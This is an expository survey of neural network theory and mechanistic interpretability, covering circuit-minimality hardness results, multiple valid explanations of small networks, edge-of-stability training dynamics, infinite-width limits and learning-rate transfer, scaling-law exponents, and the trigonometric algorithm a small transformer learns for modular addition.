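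In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use a toy network to distinguish four grades of minimality. The network has two on-off inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six parts, which compute, in order, x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0, where ⊕ means exclusive-or. The output is the exclusive-or of all six parts. Parts 2 and 3 cancel, as do parts 4 and 5, so the network outputs x₂.

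| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some part breaks the circuit | Parts 1 to 6 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | Parts 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | Parts 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No circuit with fewer parts works | Part 1 |

The whole network is quasi-minimal because it stops working without part 1, even though part 6 does nothing. Parts 1, 2 and 3 look minimal when parts are removed one at a time, but removing parts 2 and 3 together does no harm. Parts 2 and 4 together compute x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂, which neither can do alone. They suggest a different explanation of how the network works than part 1 does, since part 1 copies x₂ directly.

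Some questions about redundancy also become tractable when narrowed. Checking whether removing some combination of units from a chosen group of 20 would change the output on a given input takes at most about a million tests, however large the rest of the network is. Checking this for every input is tractable only if the network also has few input units.

### Does complete access help?

In their 2024 paper, Adolfi and colleagues challenge the belief that networks are a shortcut to understanding because they are fully observable. They quote several researchers who hold this belief, including Lindsay. The paper's theorems assume complete access to the network. Even a researcher who has every weight, can remove any unit and never makes a measurement error may still face an infeasible search.

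Adolfi and colleagues conclude that access does not "translate directly into efficient queriability or controllability" and that its value may be overstated. The first conclusion follows from the proofs, but the second is less convincing, because someone looking for the smallest circuit in a brain faces a similar search as well as the difficulties of recording and stimulating cells. Access makes each test easier but doesn't reduce the number of tests needed in the worst case.

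Access also determines whether some questions can be answered at all. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two small systems with identical input-output behaviour at a chosen delay. One has four units that feed back into one another, and the other is a chain without feedback. Setting the input and reading the output at that delay cannot tell them apart, however many trials are run. Recording one internal unit as well gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right system after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials.

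### From the worst case to trained networks

An intractability proof shows that no fast method works on every network. The proofs use networks whose weights are constructed to encode clique problems, and nobody would train such a network. Gradient descent might produce only networks whose circuits are easy to find, just as many real scheduling problems are easy even though scheduling in general is NP-hard.

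Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have such helpful structure, but they write that the evidence so far is against it. Existing search methods often give conflicting results or return circuits that don't behave like the model. This is weak evidence, since a poor method gives messy results even on an easy problem. They also prove that no fast method can be right in all but a small number of cases. That doesn't settle the question either, because the cases include every network that anyone could write down, and trained networks are a tiny and unusual share of those.

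A widely used search method from Conmy and colleagues removes components one at a time, as long as the model's behaviour hardly changes. It is fast, so it can't find minimal circuits in general. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that it sometimes gives interesting results because it is good at finding quasi-minimal circuits.

Hadad and colleagues proved that this kind of search, which removes parts one by one, always ends in a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it, a condition called monotonicity. The toy network violates this condition because part 1 works alone but parts 1 and 2 together do not. Certain strict tests guarantee monotonicity. Roughly, they require the circuit to match the model over a whole range of inputs, even when the removed parts are set to any values they could take over an equally wide or wider range.

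Finding the smallest circuit still involves an NP-complete step, but modern solvers can often handle it. In experiments on small image networks, Hadad and colleagues used this step to calculate a lower limit on circuit size. Despite the worst-case result, in some runs the simple search found a circuit of exactly that size, so no smaller one was possible.

They also measured how much longer it takes to guarantee that a circuit stays close to the model's output under every small change to the input images. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the ordinary method, which checks circuits only on sample images, took 0.3 seconds and found circuits of about 13 neurons, but only 19% of them met this standard. A version that proved each step with verification software took about ten minutes. Its circuits had about 16 neurons, and every circuit met the standard. On three other image tasks, between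 9.5% and 46.5% of the ordinary method's circuits did. Verification software can't yet handle state-of-the-art models, so nobody can obtain this kind of guarantee for a large language model.

### Useful circuits in language models

He and colleagues settled for a weaker guarantee and made much more progress. They studied seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters on three tasks, such as recalling a country's capital. They tested attention heads, which move information from one position in a text to another. They copied the outputs of a few heads from a run on one prompt into a run on another prompt with a different correct answer. The heads passed if the model then preferred the first prompt's answer in more than a set share of cases, such as 90%.

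One example is enough to show that some set of at most k heads passes. The team used a heuristic search to propose candidates, then ran new trials until the risk of a false claim was at most 5%. They certified 220 of 223 such claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each.

Proving that no smaller set passes takes more computation, because it means showing that every smaller set fails. Ruling out all the single heads in a model took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out all the pairs took 100,000 to 300,000. The largest number of pairs was 165,600, which corresponds to 576 heads. A model with that many heads has about 32 million sets of three and 4.5 billion sets of four, so exhaustive proofs of minimality soon become impractical.

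This is good evidence that worst-case hardness needn't prevent people from finding useful circuits. Someone who wants to change how a model recalls capitals can work with three heads without knowing whether two would do. But the results don't solve the problem that Adolfi and colleagues studied. The rest of the model keeps running during the test, so the heads are enough to carry the answer but may not be enough to compute it. The guarantee also covers only average success on one kind of prompt. A safety auditor who needs to know that a model has no second route to a dangerous behaviour would have to rule out every other circuit, and finding one circuit doesn't do that.

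### Different weights for the same function

Even a researcher who could search every circuit might not end up with one answer. The simplest reason is that different weights can produce exactly the same function. The exclusive-or network computes

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Multiply the second unit's incoming weights and bias by 10, and divide its outgoing weight by 10:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 0.2·ReLU(10x₁ + 10x₂ − 10)

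On (1,1) the second unit's activation is now 10 instead of 1, but its contribution to the output is still −2. Its contribution is also unchanged on every other input, because multiplying a ReLU's input by 10 also multiplies its output by 10. Any positive number works in place of 10, so infinitely many sets of weights compute this function.

The size of a single weight therefore means little unless one knows the scale of its unit. The effect of fixing a unit at a given value also depends on that scale. On the input (1,1), fixing the second unit at 0.25 gives y = 1.5 in the original network but 1.95 in the rescaled one. Fixing it at its average activation gives 1.5 in both networks, because the average also grows tenfold, from 0.25 to 2.5.

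Reordering the units of a hidden layer, along with their connections, also leaves the network's function unchanged. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) treats weights that differ only by reordering and positive rescaling as equivalent. The question of identifiability is whether the network's function determines the weights apart from such changes. Mathematicians answered it in the 1990s for networks that use the smooth function tanh instead of ReLU. In those networks, according to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026), the function determines the weights except for the order of the units and sign flips.

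ReLU networks can have further freedoms. Since ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u, a layer can use four units to compute

ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) + ReLU(v) − ReLU(−v) = u + v

and any other u and v with the same sum will give the same output. One network might use u = x₁ and v = x₂, and another u = 2x₁ and v = x₂ − x₁. Their units respond to different things, and no rescaling or reordering turns one into the other.

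Such cases are rare in networks with one hidden layer, and mathematicians have classified all of these cases. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) describes the general problem for more hidden layers as unsolved. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, from the same month, states a more hopeful claim in its title.

This kind of non-uniqueness is mostly a nuisance for someone studying one trained network, because the weights are fixed and a researcher can allow for rescaling by adopting a convention. It matters more when researchers compare two networks or try to infer weights from behaviour alone.

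### Tens of thousands of explanations for one small network

A harder problem is that several explanations can fit the same network even when its weights are fixed. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive-or. The network was small enough to list and test every circuit, which is impossible in a language model.

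They followed two common strategies. The first looks for a circuit that gives the right answers by itself and then interprets its units as logic gates, such as "and" or "or". With this strategy, they found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. The circuits had an average of about 536 interpretations each that were consistent with their activations, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

The second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. Many algorithms compute exclusive-or. One checks that at least one input is on and that they are not both on. Another checks whether the first is on without the second, or the second without the first. To test whether a group of neurons stores the result of an intermediate step, researchers change that result in the algorithm, make the matching change to the neurons, and see whether the outputs still agree. Méloux and colleagues tried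 two algorithms and found that both matched the network with perfect agreement, in a total of 159 ways.

As the hidden layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one explanation under the first strategy.

Part of this abundance comes from lenient tests. A circuit passes if its answers are right, so adding a unit that doesn't change the answers can create another passing circuit. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. A language model has far more to learn for its size than a network that computes exclusive-or. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might not carry over to large models, but argue that anyone who expects it to disappear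 should show why. They found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One reply is that an explanation only has to be useful. Physicists can describe a pendulum using forces or energies, and they choose whichever makes the calculation easier. Méloux and colleagues give a similar example from mechanics and take the reply seriously. If an engineer can use either of two accounts to predict a network's behaviour and work out how to change it, they may have no reason to prefer one.

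The reply is weaker when the explanations match only on the tests that researchers have run. The exclusive-or network has four basic inputs, so an explanation that is right about all of them can be wrong about little else. A language model can always be given new prompts, and two explanations that fit the same thousand may predict different responses to the next one. If one explanation is that the model refuses a request because it recognises the harm, and the other is that it reacts to certain words, they may predict different responses when someone rephrases the request.

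Choosing the simplest explanation removes some of the ambiguity, but Méloux and colleagues found that it still left more than one explanation in their networks. They also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They suggest stricter tests, which would also require a reason for excluding each part. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points to the opposite danger, that an all-or-nothing standard does not allow for explanations that are partly right. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, see attention shifting from what researchers can observe in a model to how those observations support an explanation. Simon and colleagues found no shared definition of a mechanistic description, and without one, any count of explanations depends on which tests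 researchers choose.

A narrow enough question can have a unique answer even in a real language model. He and colleagues examined five copies of GPT-2 small that other researchers had trained from different random seeds. GPT-2 small is an early language model with 144 attention heads. The models' task was to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. At a success threshold of 90%, no single head was enough in any of the five copies, but in each copy exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs was. In OpenAI's original GPT-2 small, the smallest sufficient set had three heads.

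These answers depend on the threshold. At 95%, some of the five copies needed three heads instead of two, and in one copy the number rose from two to three and fell back to two during the second half of training. Knowing which heads are needed also doesn't show what they compute, and most of the competing explanations Méloux and colleagues found were about what a network's parts compute.

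## How much of training can theory predict?

The hardness results concern searches inside a finished network. Predicting how fast the loss will fall, or which learning rate will make training break down, may not require finding any circuits. Simon and colleagues propose a theory called learning mechanics to make such predictions. They want numerical predictions that experiments could refute and that hold for typical networks, whereas classical theory looked for guarantees that hold even in the worst case. They think a theory that described every weight would be too detailed to be useful.

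### Why classical guarantees fail

Classical learning theory asks how much worse a model will do on new examples than on the ones it trained on. A typical guarantee covers a model that can compute any of M different functions. If it trains on n independent examples, then with 95% probability the gap between the two error rates is at most

√((ln M + 3) / 2n)

With 50,000 examples and a choice among 1,000 simple rules, the formula gives about 0.01, or one percentage point. A network with a million 16-bit weights has 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, so with the same number of examples the formula gives 10.5, or 1,050 percentage points. No error rate can exceed 100%, so this guarantee provides no information about the network's error.

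Theorists have finer measures of a model's flexibility than M, but these have problems too. In 2016 researchers found that standard image networks can learn to reproduce randomly assigned labels, which contain no pattern that applies to new images. The same networks do well on new images when trained on real labels. A theory based only on which functions a network can compute cannot explain the difference, because the network is the same in both cases. The explanation must involve the data, the training process, or both.

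Classical optimisation theory has a similar gap. Its cleanest results are for convex losses, which are bowl-shaped and have no separate valleys where training can get stuck. Neural network losses aren't convex, yet training usually works. Simon and colleagues conclude that theorists now have to study training as scientists study a natural process, by measuring it and looking for regularities.

### Strong patterns come first

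One way to make training solvable is to remove the nonlinear function from every unit. The result is called a deep linear network, and the earlier two-weight network θ₁θ₂x is the smallest example. Call its overall strength a = θ₁θ₂, and suppose the correct strength is s. If the inputs have an average square of 1, the loss is

L = ½(s − θ₁θ₂)²

When the learning rate η is small, the weights change almost smoothly, and differential equations can replace the separate steps:

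τ dθ₁/dt = θ₂(s − a)

τ dθ₂/dt = θ₁(s − a)

Here τ = 1/η sets the time scale. By the product rule, a changes according to

τ da/dt = (θ₁² + θ₂²)(s − a)

The two equations also keep θ₁² − θ₂² constant, because both squares grow at the same rate. If the weights start out equal, they therefore stay equal, each square equals a, and

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

The factor s − a makes learning slow down near the right answer, as one would expect. The factor a also makes learning slow at the start, because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight and both are small. Learning therefore follows an S-shaped curve. Solving the equation gives the time needed to get from a starting strength a₀ to any strength a:

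t = (τ/2s) ln[a(s − a₀) / a₀(s − a)]

With τ = 1 and a₀ = 0.01, the formula gives these times for two values of s:

| Correct strength | 10% learned | 50% learned | 90% learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 4 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| s = 1 | 1.20 | 2.30 | 3.40 |

When the stronger pattern is 90% learned, the weaker one has reached only about 7%. Depth causes this separation, since in a single-layer network the equation is τ da/dt = s − a and both patterns reach 90% at about t = 2.3. Smaller starting weights increase the separation. With a₀ = 0.0001, the stronger pattern reaches 90% at t = 1.6 and the weaker one at t = 5.7.

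A network with many inputs and outputs has many such patterns, called modes. Each mode links a combination of inputs to a combination of outputs, and its strength depends on how closely the two vary together in the data. In a network that learns the properties of living things, for example, a strong mode might separate animals from plants, and a weaker one might separate birds from fish. Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that each mode follows its own equation of this kind if the inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally, and if the starting weights already line up with the modes. The network then learns the modes in order of strength, strongest first. Real training meets neither condition exactly, but Simon and colleagues report that ordinary nonlinear networks often learn simpler functions before more complex ones.

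Nonlinear networks also have constants like θ₁² − θ₂². Researchers later proved that each way of continuously changing the weights without changing the network's function, such as rescaling a ReLU unit, gives a quantity that stays constant under smooth training. Symmetries lead to conservation laws in physics in much the same way. Ordinary training uses finite steps and random batches, so these quantities drift slightly, in a way theorists can predict.

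Deep linear networks can't classify photographs or write text, so the exact times in the table mean little for practical models. They are useful because they isolate the effect of multiplying layers together, which causes the order of learning. This would be hard to establish by watching a large network in which everything else is also changing.

### The edge of stability

The smooth equations assume small steps. With larger steps, gradient descent can fail even on a simple bowl-shaped loss. Take L(x) = ½Sx², where the curvature S measures how sharply the sides of the bowl bend upwards. The gradient is Sx, so one step gives

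x(t+1) = (1 − ηS)x(t)

This shrinks x only if 1 − ηS lies between −1 and 1, which requires S < 2/η. For a learning rate of 0.01, the threshold is 200. At a curvature of 150, each step multiplies x by −0.5, so x jumps across the bowl but still approaches the bottom. At 210, each step multiplies x by −1.1, and after 100 steps x is nearly 14,000 times as far from the bottom as when it started.

A network's loss curves by different amounts in different directions, and researchers call the largest curvature the sharpness. The bowl example suggests that training should work only if the sharpness stays below 2/η. But in 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that when they trained networks on all their data at every step, the sharpness rose to 2/η and then hovered there, while the loss continued to fall over the long run. They called this regime the edge of stability.

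Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, follow one such run in detail. They trained a small image network at a learning rate of 0.01, and its sharpness reached 200 at about step 2,900. The weights then began to jump back and forth along the sharpest direction, and the loss rose. On the bowl, the loss would have kept rising without limit. But in the network, the sharpness suddenly fell below 200, the jumps died down, and the cycle began again. At about step 3,600, a second direction also reached the threshold.

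A loss with two weights shows what brings the sharpness down:

L(x, y) = ½yx² − 0.005y

This describes a valley in which x measures the position across and y the position along. The curvature across the valley is y. The second term gives gradient descent a reason to move towards larger y, where the valley is narrower, just as training tends to raise the sharpness of real networks. Each step changes y by

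η(0.005 − ½x²)

On the valley floor x is zero, so y rises. Once y passes 200, x starts jumping from side to side, further each time. The sign of x flips at every step but x² stays positive, so once the jumps exceed 0.1 in either direction, every step lowers y. This brings y, the curvature, back under 200, and the jumps shrink.

The same mechanism works in real networks. Let w be a point on the valley floor, u the sharpest direction and x the displacement along it. Then the gradient is approximately

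∇L(w + xu) ≈ ∇L(w) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w)

The middle term changes sign from step to step and causes the jumps. The last term comes from the third-order part of the loss, which classical analyses usually leave out. This term always points the same way, so subtracting the gradient moves the weights towards lower sharpness. Damian and colleagues worked out this explanation, known as self-stabilisation, in 2023.

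Predicting each jump is still very hard, especially when several directions are unstable and the motion becomes chaotic. Cohen and colleagues therefore predict the average path, which they call the central flow. When one direction is at the threshold, it follows

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

where σ² is the average squared size of the jumps. They take from observation that the sharpness stops at 2/η, and only one value of σ² can hold it there. In the two-weight valley, y stays level on average only if x² averages 0.01. The jumps then add ½ × 200 × 0.01 = 1 to the average loss.

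Cohen and colleagues tested such predictions on several kinds of network. The central flow stayed close to the real path of the weights, while the path calculated without the sharpness term moved steadily further away. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the size of the jumps in each unstable direction, even when three directions were unstable at once. These are demanding tests because the theory has no constants that can be fitted to the run.

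The central flow also shows that a higher learning rate both moves the weights faster and lowers the sharpness limit, which changes the path that training takes. The loss along the central flow never rises, which explains how a network can improve steadily while its measured loss goes up and down.

Calculating the central flow takes so much computing time that it is practical only for small networks and datasets. Cohen and colleagues derived the flow by informal reasoning, and their version does not cover random batches or momentum, a common refinement in which each step also depends on earlier ones. The flow becomes less accurate at high learning rates, and it works less well with cross-entropy, the loss that language models use, than with squared error.

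*Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) removes the restriction on momentum. It derives central flows for momentum and for Adam and AdamW, the methods most often used to train language models. It also explains how central flow relates to rod flow, a rival theory that follows the midpoint between two successive positions and the distance between them. Rod flow averages out only the jumps from side to side, so it still shows how the jumps grow and shrink. Central flow averages out this growth and shrinkage too, leaving the slow drift of the weights. Both flows follow from a single function of two successive positions, the edge coupling. Its flat points are the places where gradient descent either stops or returns to the same position every two steps. On the simple bowl, a two-step cycle away from the bottom is possible only if (1 − ηS)² = 1, which means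 S = 2/η.

These equations still use the gradient of the loss over the whole training set instead of estimating it from small batches. No one has a general explanation of why the sharpness of real networks rises in the first place. Cohen and colleagues also point out that their analysis never uses the fact that the loss comes from a neural network. The analysis can predict where the weights will go, but it doesn't show what the network learns along the way.

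### Networks of infinite width

Physicists often simplify a system by imagining it infinitely large. The gas law that relates pressure, volume and temperature holds exactly only for infinitely many particles, but it works well for a real tank of gas. Theorists similarly imagine networks of infinite width, where width is the number of units in each hidden layer. Depending on how they scale the weights, they get one of two very different limits.

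In a network with one hidden layer of n units, suppose each unit initially contributes a random number of about size 1 to the output. Positive and negative contributions partly cancel, so their sum is about √n, and dividing it by √n keeps the starting output at about 1 for any width. Each outgoing weight then has a gradient of about 1/√n, and one training step moves it by about that much. The division by √n reduces the effect of this move on the output to about 1/n, but n such effects in the same direction add up to about 1. The network can therefore change its output substantially while each weight hardly moves, by about 0.01 with 10,000 units.

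Theorists call this the lazy limit. Because the weights stay close to where they started, the output is almost a linear function of them, and mathematicians can solve the whole training process. The solution depends on the neural tangent kernel,

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where f is the network's output and the gradients are with respect to its weights at the start of training. The kernel measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. In the one-weight network that learned to turn 2 into 6, the first step raised the output for 2 by 3.2 and the output for 3 by 4.8. The ratio is 1.5, which is K(2, 3)/K(2, 2) = 6/4. For a lazy network, theorists can use the kernel to predict how well it will do on new examples.

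These predictions are often too pessimistic for real networks because they describe lazy networks, whose hidden units keep nearly the same responses throughout training. A lazy network can use only the random features it started with, while most practical networks learn new ones, such as detectors for curves or faces.

Dividing the output by n instead of √n leads to the feature-learning limit. The output then starts close to zero, so the weights have to move much further to produce a useful one.

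| | Divide by √n | Divide by n |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the starting output | About 1 | About 1/√n |
| Movement of each weight | About 1/√n | About 1 |
| Responses of the hidden units | Nearly fixed | Change during training |

The second column also requires a learning rate that grows with n, because each gradient is now only about 1/n.

The two kinds of behaviour also occur at finite width. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment by Chizat and colleagues, in which a network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its incoming weights grew and gathered around the three directions used by the smaller network. When they multiplied it by 30, the loss still fell, but the weights barely changed.

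### Reusing a learning rate

The feature-learning limit has an important practical use in choosing learning rates for large models. Trying many rates on a full-size model takes too much compute, so developers would like to tune the rate on a small model and reuse it. With the usual settings this fails because the best rate changes with width.

At each step, Adam changes every weight of a hidden unit by roughly the learning rate, η, whatever the size of the weight's gradient. For a single example, these changes all push the unit's total input in the same direction. If the unit has n inputs of about size 1, where n is the network's width, its total input changes by about nη. With a learning rate of 0.001, the change is about 0.26 at a width of 256 and about 4.1 at a width of 4,096. The larger change may be enough to wreck what the unit has learned. Dividing the learning rate by 16 brings the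 change back to 0.26.

Greg Yang and colleagues worked out such corrections for all the layers of a network. In their recipe, the Maximal Update Parameterization or µP, they write the learning rate as η₀ × widthᶜ and choose the exponent c so that features keep changing by a useful amount as the width grows. Some other exponents also let the network train without exploding but freeze its features, as in the lazy limit. In tests on language models of different widths, the best η₀ fell with width under the usual settings but stayed almost constant under µP. Developers can therefore find η₀ on a small model and use it on a much larger one.

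The theory doesn't fully explain this success. It applies to infinitely wide networks, while practical networks have widths far smaller than the number of examples they train on. Reusing a learning rate works only if the best rate stops changing much at modest widths, and the infinite-width limit alone doesn't guarantee this. Researchers have some evidence that the few statistics that determine the best rate settle quickly as width grows. For depth, theorists have found two ways of scaling the layers, and Simon and colleagues write that it is not yet clear which matters more.

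Many theorists suspect that every practical network is a rough approximation to an infinite one, as a weather model's grid approximates continuous air. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis. Researchers could refute it by finding a benefit of finite size that they could not get any other way.

### What scaling laws predict

A learning rate is something developers choose, but they also want to know how good the finished model will be. Scaling laws are the best-known tool for this. Within a family of similar networks, the loss falls as a power of the amount of data, the number of weights or the amount of computation, as long as the other two are not the bottleneck. For P tokens of data the law is

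L(P) − L∞ ∝ P^(−α)

where L∞ is the part of the loss that no amount of data would remove. An exponent α of 0.185 means that doubling the data reduces the rest of the loss by 12%, and halving it takes 42 times as much data. With an exponent of 0.141, halving it takes about 136 times as much. A small difference in the exponent can therefore decide whether a larger training run is worth the money. Developers estimate it by training a series of smaller models and extending the line.

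They don't need a theory for that, but without one they can't tell when the line will bend or what would make it steeper. One way a power law can arise is if a task consists of many separate facts, and failing to learn fact number k adds 1/k² to the loss. A model that has learned the ten most important facts then has a loss of about 0.095, and one that has learned the first hundred has a loss of about 0.01. Learning ten times as many facts cuts the loss to about a tenth, so the power law in the importance of the facts produces a power law in the loss. If the number of facts were finite, the law would eventually break down.

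*A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, 2022) describes a fuller model in which power laws in the statistics of the data produce power laws in the loss, and the loss stops improving when the power law in the data ends. Other theorists start from the number of dimensions in which the data vary, or from superposition. Some find power laws even when the data contain none. Since many different theories produce a power law, producing one is only weak evidence for a theory, and predicting the exponent is a much better test.

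Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, pass that test in a limited case. They start from two properties of text. First, the correlation between tokens weakens with distance, and its strength falls roughly as n^(−β) for tokens n apart. Second, longer contexts make the next token easier to predict, but with diminishing returns. With a context of n tokens, the uncertainty that a longer context could still remove falls roughly as n^(−γ).

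With only P tokens of training data, random variation produces false correlations of about size P^(−1/2). A model can learn a real correlation only if it is stronger than that, so the longest useful distance n* satisfies

n*^(−β) = P^(−1/2), or n* = P^(1/(2β))

If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, the remaining loss comes from the words beyond it and falls as n*^(−γ). Substituting for n* gives

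α = γ/(2β)

The team measured both properties in two collections of text and compared the formula with the loss of small language models trained from scratch:

| Collection | γ | β | Predicted α |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText, articles from Wikipedia | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

For TinyStories, ten times as much data should make the useful context about 3.7 times as long and reduce the remaining loss by about 35%. The slopes measured in the trained models matched the predictions over most of the range tested. Cagnetta and colleagues also confirmed a more detailed prediction, that learning curves for contexts of different lengths fall onto a single curve when rescaled using β and γ. One model family fitted better with a β smaller than the measured value, and they do not explain why.

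The formula has no adjustable constants, but using it requires trained models. Most long sequences of tokens are too rare to count, so the team estimated γ from the losses of the models trained on the most data. Different architectures gave similar values, which supports the view that γ is a property of the text. A developer who has to train a good model before calculating the exponent saves less work than one might expect from the formula.

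The theory covers only the case in which the amount of data limits performance, and doesn't predict how the loss depends on the number of weights or the amount of computation. Cagnetta and colleagues expect their assumption of fast learning to fail for shallow networks. Their models learned to use contexts of only a few tens of tokens, while leading models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of more than 100,000. In WikiText, correlations fall at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens. If the useful context grew past that point, the formula would predict a different exponent.

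Simon and colleagues cite this work as progress but still list predicting exponents as an open problem. They think nobody can yet do this robustly across realistic settings, partly because the exponents may depend on the architecture and training method as well as the data.

### Does learning mechanics help anyone?

In April 2026 one reviewer of Simon and colleagues' paper called it a useful introduction but found its applications weak. The reviewer argued that theorists had mostly explained phenomena experimenters already knew about, and that these explanations had led mainly to more theory. Rules for scaling learning rates were the notable exception, but the reviewer thought even those could have come from experiments or toy models. The reviewer had also heard from engineers that academic theory had been of no use in building large language models.

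The criticism is partly right. The argument about Adam above gives a rule for hidden layers in a few lines, without taking any limit. Scaling laws are also weak evidence for the value of theory, because researchers discovered them by measurement and developers can use them without knowing why they hold. But central flow predicts the size of the jumps and the path of the weights in advance, as well as explaining known facts. So far this has mostly benefited other researchers, because the calculation takes much more compute than the training run it describes.

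Simon and colleagues anticipated these doubts. They accept that a theory of a whole language model will take a long time, but hope that theories of its parts will be useful sooner. Besides learning rates, they mention new optimisers and a method that uses the neural tangent kernel to trace a model's output back to particular training examples. They argue that decades of failure don't settle the matter, because large networks are recent, many more researchers now study them, and other sciences also took decades to mature.

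The reviewer also objects to the scope of learning mechanics. It isn't meant to identify which algorithm a particular network has learned, so it could succeed completely and still not help someone check a model for dangerous behaviour. On this view, it would be a theory of only some aspects of deep learning, which is less than the paper's title suggests. Simon and colleagues largely agree about the division of labour and leave questions of meaning to mechanistic interpretability, but they hope to help with its foundations. For example, interpretability researchers often assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, or that a circuit occupies only a small part of the network. A theory of training might establish when such assumptions hold, but it hasn't yet.

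### The missing theory of data

Some critics think a theory of the structure in real data would explain more than further study of gradient descent. No-free-lunch theorems show that no learning method does better than any other on average over all conceivable data. Networks succeed because real data have structure. The critics see the gap between sophisticated theories of training and the best current models as evidence for their view.

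However, successful learning depends on a match between the data and the learner's built-in biases, so the theorems don't show that data matters more than the learning method. As the reviewer pointed out in reply, a rock learns nothing from any dataset, however well structured. The reviewer also questioned why a theory of data should be more useful in practice than the theories of training had been. Simon and colleagues answer that both kinds of theory are necessary, and they include a theory of data in their programme.

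The results on linear networks and scaling laws contain small pieces of such a theory. In a deep linear network, the data affect learning through the strength of each mode. Cagnetta and colleagues' formula represents a text collection with just two exponents. Simon and colleagues hope that a small set of statistics of the data will often be enough to determine what a network learns. Their candidates, which recur across different kinds of data, include power laws in word frequencies and in the fine detail of images, and the way sentences and scenes are built from smaller parts.

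The number of statistics a theory needs probably depends on the question. Two exponents can predict the slope of a loss curve, but they contain no information about whether a model has learned French or chess, or whether practice at one would help with the other. A theory that answered those questions would have to describe the content of the data in much more detail, and nobody has proposed one that does so for natural text.

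## How far have trained networks been reverse-engineered, and how are explanations tested?

No theory yet describes text in enough detail to predict what a model will learn from it, so researchers have to reverse-engineer the trained model to find out. They have come closest to a complete explanation with small networks that do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock.

### A network that adds on a circle

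In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do modular addition with the numbers 0 to 112. In modular addition, the count starts again after the highest number, as on a clock, where three hours after ten is one. Transformers are the networks behind most current language models. They alternate attention layers, which move information between positions in the input, with multilayer perceptrons, which process the information at each position. The main network in the study had one attention layer and one multilayer perceptron with 512 hidden units.

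The team trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon answered all the training sums correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%, a case of grokking.

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network places the numbers on circles. An ordinary clock face is enough to show the method. Neighbouring hours are 30° apart, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The network's first step turns each number into the cosine and sine of its angle:

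10 → (0.50, −0.87)

3 → (0, 1)

Adding the angles gives 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. The network has only the cosines and sines to work with, but it can combine them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y = 0.50 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y = −0.87 × 0 + 0.50 × 1 = 0.50

These are the cosine and sine of 30°. The last step gives every possible answer a score, the cosine of the angle between that answer and the point just found. The correct answer, 1, scores 1, but its neighbour 2 scores 0.87, which is uncomfortably close. A second circle, on which neighbouring hours are 150° apart, separates them:

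| Possible answer | Score on first circle | Score on second circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −1 |
| 6 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The correct answer now leads by 1 instead of 0.13. The real network used five circles for its 113 numbers. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the next number up scores about −2.

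The evidence for this account is unusually thorough. The network scores 113 possible answers to each of 12,769 sums, producing about 1.4 million scores. A formula with five adjustable numbers, one for the strength of each circle, accounted for 95% of the variation among these scores. Inside the perceptron, 433 of the 512 units closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single circle. Replacing those units with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and didn't change accuracy.

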